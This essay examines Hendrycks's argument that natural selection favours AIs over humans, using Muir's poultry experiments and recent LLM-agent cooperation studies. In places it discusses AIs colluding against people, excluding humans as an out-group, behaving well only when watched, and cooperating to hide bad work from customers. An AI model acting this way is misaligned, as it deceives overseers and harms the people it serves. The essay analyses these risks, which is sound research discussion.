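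In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* series, D. S. Wilson calls Muir's work with hens a favourite group selection experiment and answers colleagues who object that the hens were sisters. Wilson says Muir also bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage. Those cages held sisters too, but the birds became violent and egg production fell, so kinship can't explain the difference between the two lines.

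That answer depends on the second line, which is hard to find in the original reports. Muir's summary mentions only the unselected control, and Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, compared the selected hens with that control and a commercial strain. However, Muir later wrote that individual selection had made survival worse in this work. Even if Wilson is right about the design, the experiment shows only that kinship was not enough. Housing sisters together may still have been part of why selecting cages worked so well, and Wilson himself says that it produced the differences between cages on which selection acted. A kin selection theorist would describe the same effect as a result of high relatedness, because a hen that spared its cagemates was sparing birds likely to share its temperament.

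In a later experiment, reported in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) raised Japanese quail in cages of 16 and selected for weight at 43 days. In half the experiment, each cage held half-siblings, and in the other half, each cage held birds from different families. Both halves used the same statistical method to choose breeders. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per batch of chicks when families were kept together and by 0.13 grams, indistinguishable from zero, when they were mixed. Death rates were 6.6% with families together and 8.5% with families mixed, mostly from fighting and cannibalism.

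Relatedness clearly mattered, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The method scores each bird partly on its relatives' weights. When the relatives share a cage, the score also reflects how the whole cage did, so housing families together introduced some selection between groups. Muir and colleagues therefore call the experiment multilevel selection. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes selection in the same birds as kin selection, and notes that the literature uses the term inconsistently.

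Muir and colleagues' calculations also predict a response to selection in cages of unrelated birds, provided that breeders give weight to the performance of the whole cage. This is consistent with Wade's beetle experiments. When an experimenter keeps or discards entire groups, each member's chance of leaving descendants depends on how its companions fare, even if they are unrelated. West and colleagues would class what a helper gains this way as a direct benefit, which doesn't require kinship, while Wilson would call it group selection. Neither description explains what makes the members of a group succeed or fail together in nature, where no breeder selects whole groups.

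## Hendrycks's argument about groups of AIs

Muir chose which cages of hens would breed. Hendrycks expects competition between companies to select among groups of AI agents in a similar way, without anyone intending the result. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones more.

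These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks gives car designs and musical genres as other examples. The conditions imply that some selection will occur among AIs, but not how strong it will be or what it will favour.

### Companies run by AIs

In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks considers group selection as a possible source of hope. If uncooperative groups do badly, perhaps powerful AIs will cooperate with people. He rejects this because a group stays together only while it does better than some of its members would do on their own. Once humans contribute nothing useful, he argues, groups of only AIs will outcompete mixed ones.

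In a later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Hendrycks imagines an economy in which AIs run most companies. Companies whose AIs work well together produce more, and the others eventually run out of resources. But cooperation within a group can come with hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help their own troop and attack others. Hendrycks thinks AIs may be more likely to see other AIs than humans as part of their group, which could set them against humans.

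Hendrycks expects AIs to be selfish but also expects them to cooperate. The two predictions are consistent because of how he uses the word "selfish". An appendix to the 2023 paper explains that, for simplicity, the paper often calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. The reasoning is that helping a similar individual helps spread the information they share. A worker bee that dies defending the hive is an altruist as an individual, but its death helps its relatives spread the same genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of slides from April 2024, defines selfish as "egoistic+nepotistic". The word therefore covers both an AI that free rides on other AIs and one that sacrifices itself for them, so we cannot tell from the prediction of selfish AIs whether AIs will cooperate with one another.

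The textbook also has a section on levels of selection, which covers information, such as genes, and whatever carries it, such as organisms, but not group selection. The section warns that an AI might hand parts of its goal to sub-agents, which then pursue aims of their own. It also describes foxes that share all their food until one steals from the common store. The thief leaves more offspring, and thieves take over the population. Like Sober and Wilson's single group, the foxes have no rival population to compete with, so the example can't show what would happen among competing companies.

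### Two errors in the formulas

The 2023 paper states Hamilton's rule backwards, with kin selection working when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness rather than smaller. Taken literally, this would make AIs most helpful to those least related to them, including humans, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks concludes. The textbook states the rule correctly, as *rb* > *c*.

The other error is in the textbook's copy of Nowak's payoff matrix for group selection, which gives two cooperators (*n* + *m*)(*b* + *c*) instead of (*n* + *m*)(*b* − *c*). With *n* = *m* = 10, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that is 80 instead of 40. The misprint would mean that free riders could never invade a population of helpers, however large the cost of helping, *c*. The inequality in the text, *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, is correct, and the verbal argument does not depend on either error.

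### How many companies, and how separate?

Hendrycks does not put any numbers for AI companies into that inequality. Suppose an economy has 10,000 AI agents. The exact form of Traulsen and Nowak's condition, 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2), then gives very different thresholds depending on how companies divide them up:

| Companies (*m*) | Agents in each (*n*) | Threshold for *b*/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.01 |
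| 100 | 100 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 668 |

The argument is plausible for an economy of small AI firms and very weak for one in which a few large companies each run thousands of agents. However, the high threshold for large groups depends on competition inside them. A company would create that competition by copying whichever of its agents scored best individually. If it kept or replaced whole teams based on their joint results, free riders would gain much less, and cooperation could spread in large companies too.

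Movement between companies can also weaken group selection. In the 2006 model, each migrant that a group takes in over its lifetime adds one to the threshold. If each of the thousand small companies took in ten agents from elsewhere, the threshold would rise from about 1 to about 11. AI agents could move much more easily than animals, since a company can rent an agent or copy its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. But copying may not weaken group selection if a failing company adopts a successful rival's entire system, because the effect is similar to one group splitting and replacing another.

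### Copies of one model

All the agents in a company might be copies of a single model. If companies used different models, and each model's copies all behaved alike, every company would consist entirely of helpers or entirely of free riders. Relatedness within companies would be 1, so kin selection and group selection would both favour helping whenever *b* exceeded *c*. If every company used the same model in the same way, the companies would not differ, so competition between them could not favour helpful agents.

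Copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently, though, because they can have different instructions, and whether they help may depend on those instructions.

The textbook treats kin selection separately and suggests that AIs might favour their own back-ups and variants, for example when sharing computing resources. This could conflict with loyalty to a company. If copies of one model worked for rival companies, a tendency to help other copies would lead them to cooperate across companies, while a tendency to help colleagues would lead them to compete. Which tendency spreads depends on who decides what to copy. A developer whose model gained customers when its copies helped one another would favour the tendency to help copies, while companies that dropped disloyal agents would favour the tendency to help colleagues.

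A reader who commented on the 2023 paper online thought that AIs could also produce assortment by reading each other's source code. Free riders can enter a group of helpers by pretending to be helpful, or arise inside it by mutation. AIs that could read each other's code might detect the pretenders, and an AI that creates sub-agents has reason to ensure they share its goals. Groups of helpers could then keep free riders out more reliably than animals can.

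However, today's AIs are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a network's weights how it will behave. Hendrycks says that humans have this difficulty, but he suggests that other networks might be able to inspect them. It would be much easier for an agent to check that another is an exact copy with the same instructions. Either way, the reply supports the first half of Hendrycks's argument, that AIs will cooperate with one another, but does little to show whether they would also cooperate with people.

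Hendrycks proposes using such cooperation in an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a sovereign power that keeps order. Many AIs would band together to stop any one of them from exploiting the rest or seizing power, much as human groups unite against would-be tyrants. The arrangement would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people. Hendrycks therefore wants to keep the AIs dependent on humans, perhaps by designing them to work properly only if people are doing well, but he expects evolutionary pressure to erode any such dependence. The better a Leviathan controlled its members, the more capable it would also be of acting against humans, because suppressing competition within a group is one of the few things that can make the whole group work as a unit.

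### Why would the AIs exclude humans?

In the scenario of AI-run companies, the competing groups are companies, so selection would favour agents that help their own company, and the outsiders would include every AI that works for a rival. The chimpanzee example also fits this reading, because chimpanzees attack troops of other chimpanzees. Competition between companies therefore gives no reason to expect all AIs to unite against all humans. The 2006 model doesn't support that expectation either if we treat AIs as one group and humans as another, because with only two groups no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to favour cooperation.

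Hendrycks accepts part of this. In his 2023 paper, he notes that an AI may do better by competing with dissimilar AIs than by colluding with them, and warns that evolution could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict".

The argument that humans will be excluded depends mainly on the claim that they will stop being useful. If that is true, companies without people will do better even if their AIs never make sacrifices for one another, just as a factory with better machines does better. This may be a serious danger to people, but it doesn't require group selection. If people remain useful to a company, or own it, selection between companies can favour AIs that work well with people.

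Researchers have begun to study whether AIs see humans as outsiders, which is a separate, empirical question. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites several papers from 2026 on in-group bias in agents built on large language models (LLMs), including one on agents that see humans as the out-group.

### When people do the selecting

People could also influence the outcome by choosing which companies and AIs survive. In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point, arguing that AI development differs in important ways from biological evolution. In a summary for general readers, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry explains that the most important difference is between blind selection and domestication. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders control their reproduction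 and have made most of them friendly.

Boudry considers AIs domesticated because designers, customers and regulators decide which ones to keep. Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Even hostile governments do not want weapons that turn on their makers.

Hendrycks had already answered some of this in the appendix to the 2023 paper. He sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally want. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that AIs that can recognise a test could behave well only while someone is watching.

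Muir's experiment with hens suggests that each side is partly right. Someone who selects groups can make them less violent, but Muir could measure the results by counting eggs and dead hens. A customer can judge a company's prices and products, but may never find out how its AIs produced them. Choosing companies by visible results would therefore favour agents that cooperate to hide bad work as well as those that cooperate to do good work. Aviation is an unusually favourable comparison because plane crashes are hard to hide. Human choice can protect people when they can see the harm and are able to reject the companies that cause it.

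Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs might well evolve a drive for dominance if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls it strange that writers on AI risk neglect natural selection, since it is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that nobody had worked out the argument formally. He asked for a model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do. If AIs stopped working for people altogether, people might stop investing in them. The inequality in the textbook is not such a model, because it describes only helpers and free riders and has no humans who choose between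 them. The book's website cautiously says, on its page *Collective Action Problems*, that applying Darwinism beyond biology "may also provide a useful lens" on how humans could lose control of AI.

### Experiments with artificial agents

Several experiments have put AI agents into groups, but most do not let whole groups spread or die out. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested the idea from Efferson and colleagues that repeated interaction and group competition work best together. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. In one condition, each agent played every other agent and tried to maximise its own score. In another, the agents were split into two teams of three, played only against members of the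 other team, and competed for the highest team score. The third condition combined the two.

Two of the three models cooperated most when repeated interaction and group competition were combined. Qwen3 cooperated 32% of the time in that condition, compared with 22% under repeated interaction alone and 23% under group competition alone. Phi4's rates were 43%, 21% and 13%. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most under group competition alone (59%). Tonini and Galke think this may be because it understood the game less well.

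Nothing evolved in this experiment, since no team or strategy replaced another. The instructions also changed between conditions. An agent aiming for a high team score should always cooperate with a teammate, because the pair then gets 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. Much of the increase may therefore have come only from the models following their instructions.

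Cooperative groups do not always do better. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports simulations in which all-altruist groups survived longer than others in a harsh environment, but groups with equal numbers of altruists and selfish agents survived longer in a rich one. Successful groups could not replace the others in these simulations.

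Other experiments select individuals. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a giving game over ten generations. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the top half of the agents survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. Group selection could act on differences like these, but the populations never competed with one another. The design also could not rule out that the models tended to change strategies in a certain direction even without selection.

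Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to group selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that ran a strategy written by one of three models under either "Collective" or "Selfish" instructions. Across a standard set of situations in one game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time under Collective instructions and 8% under Selfish ones. In each generation, the assistants played in random groups, and users tended to copy the model and instructions of others who had earned more. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best.

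| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster together | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results for small groups in the first and third games. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and such groups can earn a lot. But the simulation formed new groups at random, and no group reproduced or died out. Wilson's result implies that altruism should not spread under those conditions.

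A simpler explanation is that contributors lost less in small groups. In the first game, the fund doubled all contributions and shared them equally, so contributors got back half of what they put in in groups of 4 and about 3% in groups of 64. Many strategies also responded to how many others had contributed, so one player's contribution could lead others to contribute, especially in a small group. Even then, Selfish users were the majority in the first game. Without selection, random switching between the two kinds of instructions would have kept each near 50%, so only the third game shows an advantage for Collective users.

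*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) describes an older DeepMind experiment that did select on group performance. Each agent had two neural networks, one that learned how to act and another that determined what the agent found rewarding. In one version, all members of a group shared a reward network, and the networks that led to high total group scores left more copies. These agents learned to cooperate in two games where each player could gain by exploiting a common resource or leaving its upkeep to others. Since groupmates had identical reward networks, selection on those networks could not favour one member of a group over another, much as in a company staffed entirely by copies of one model.
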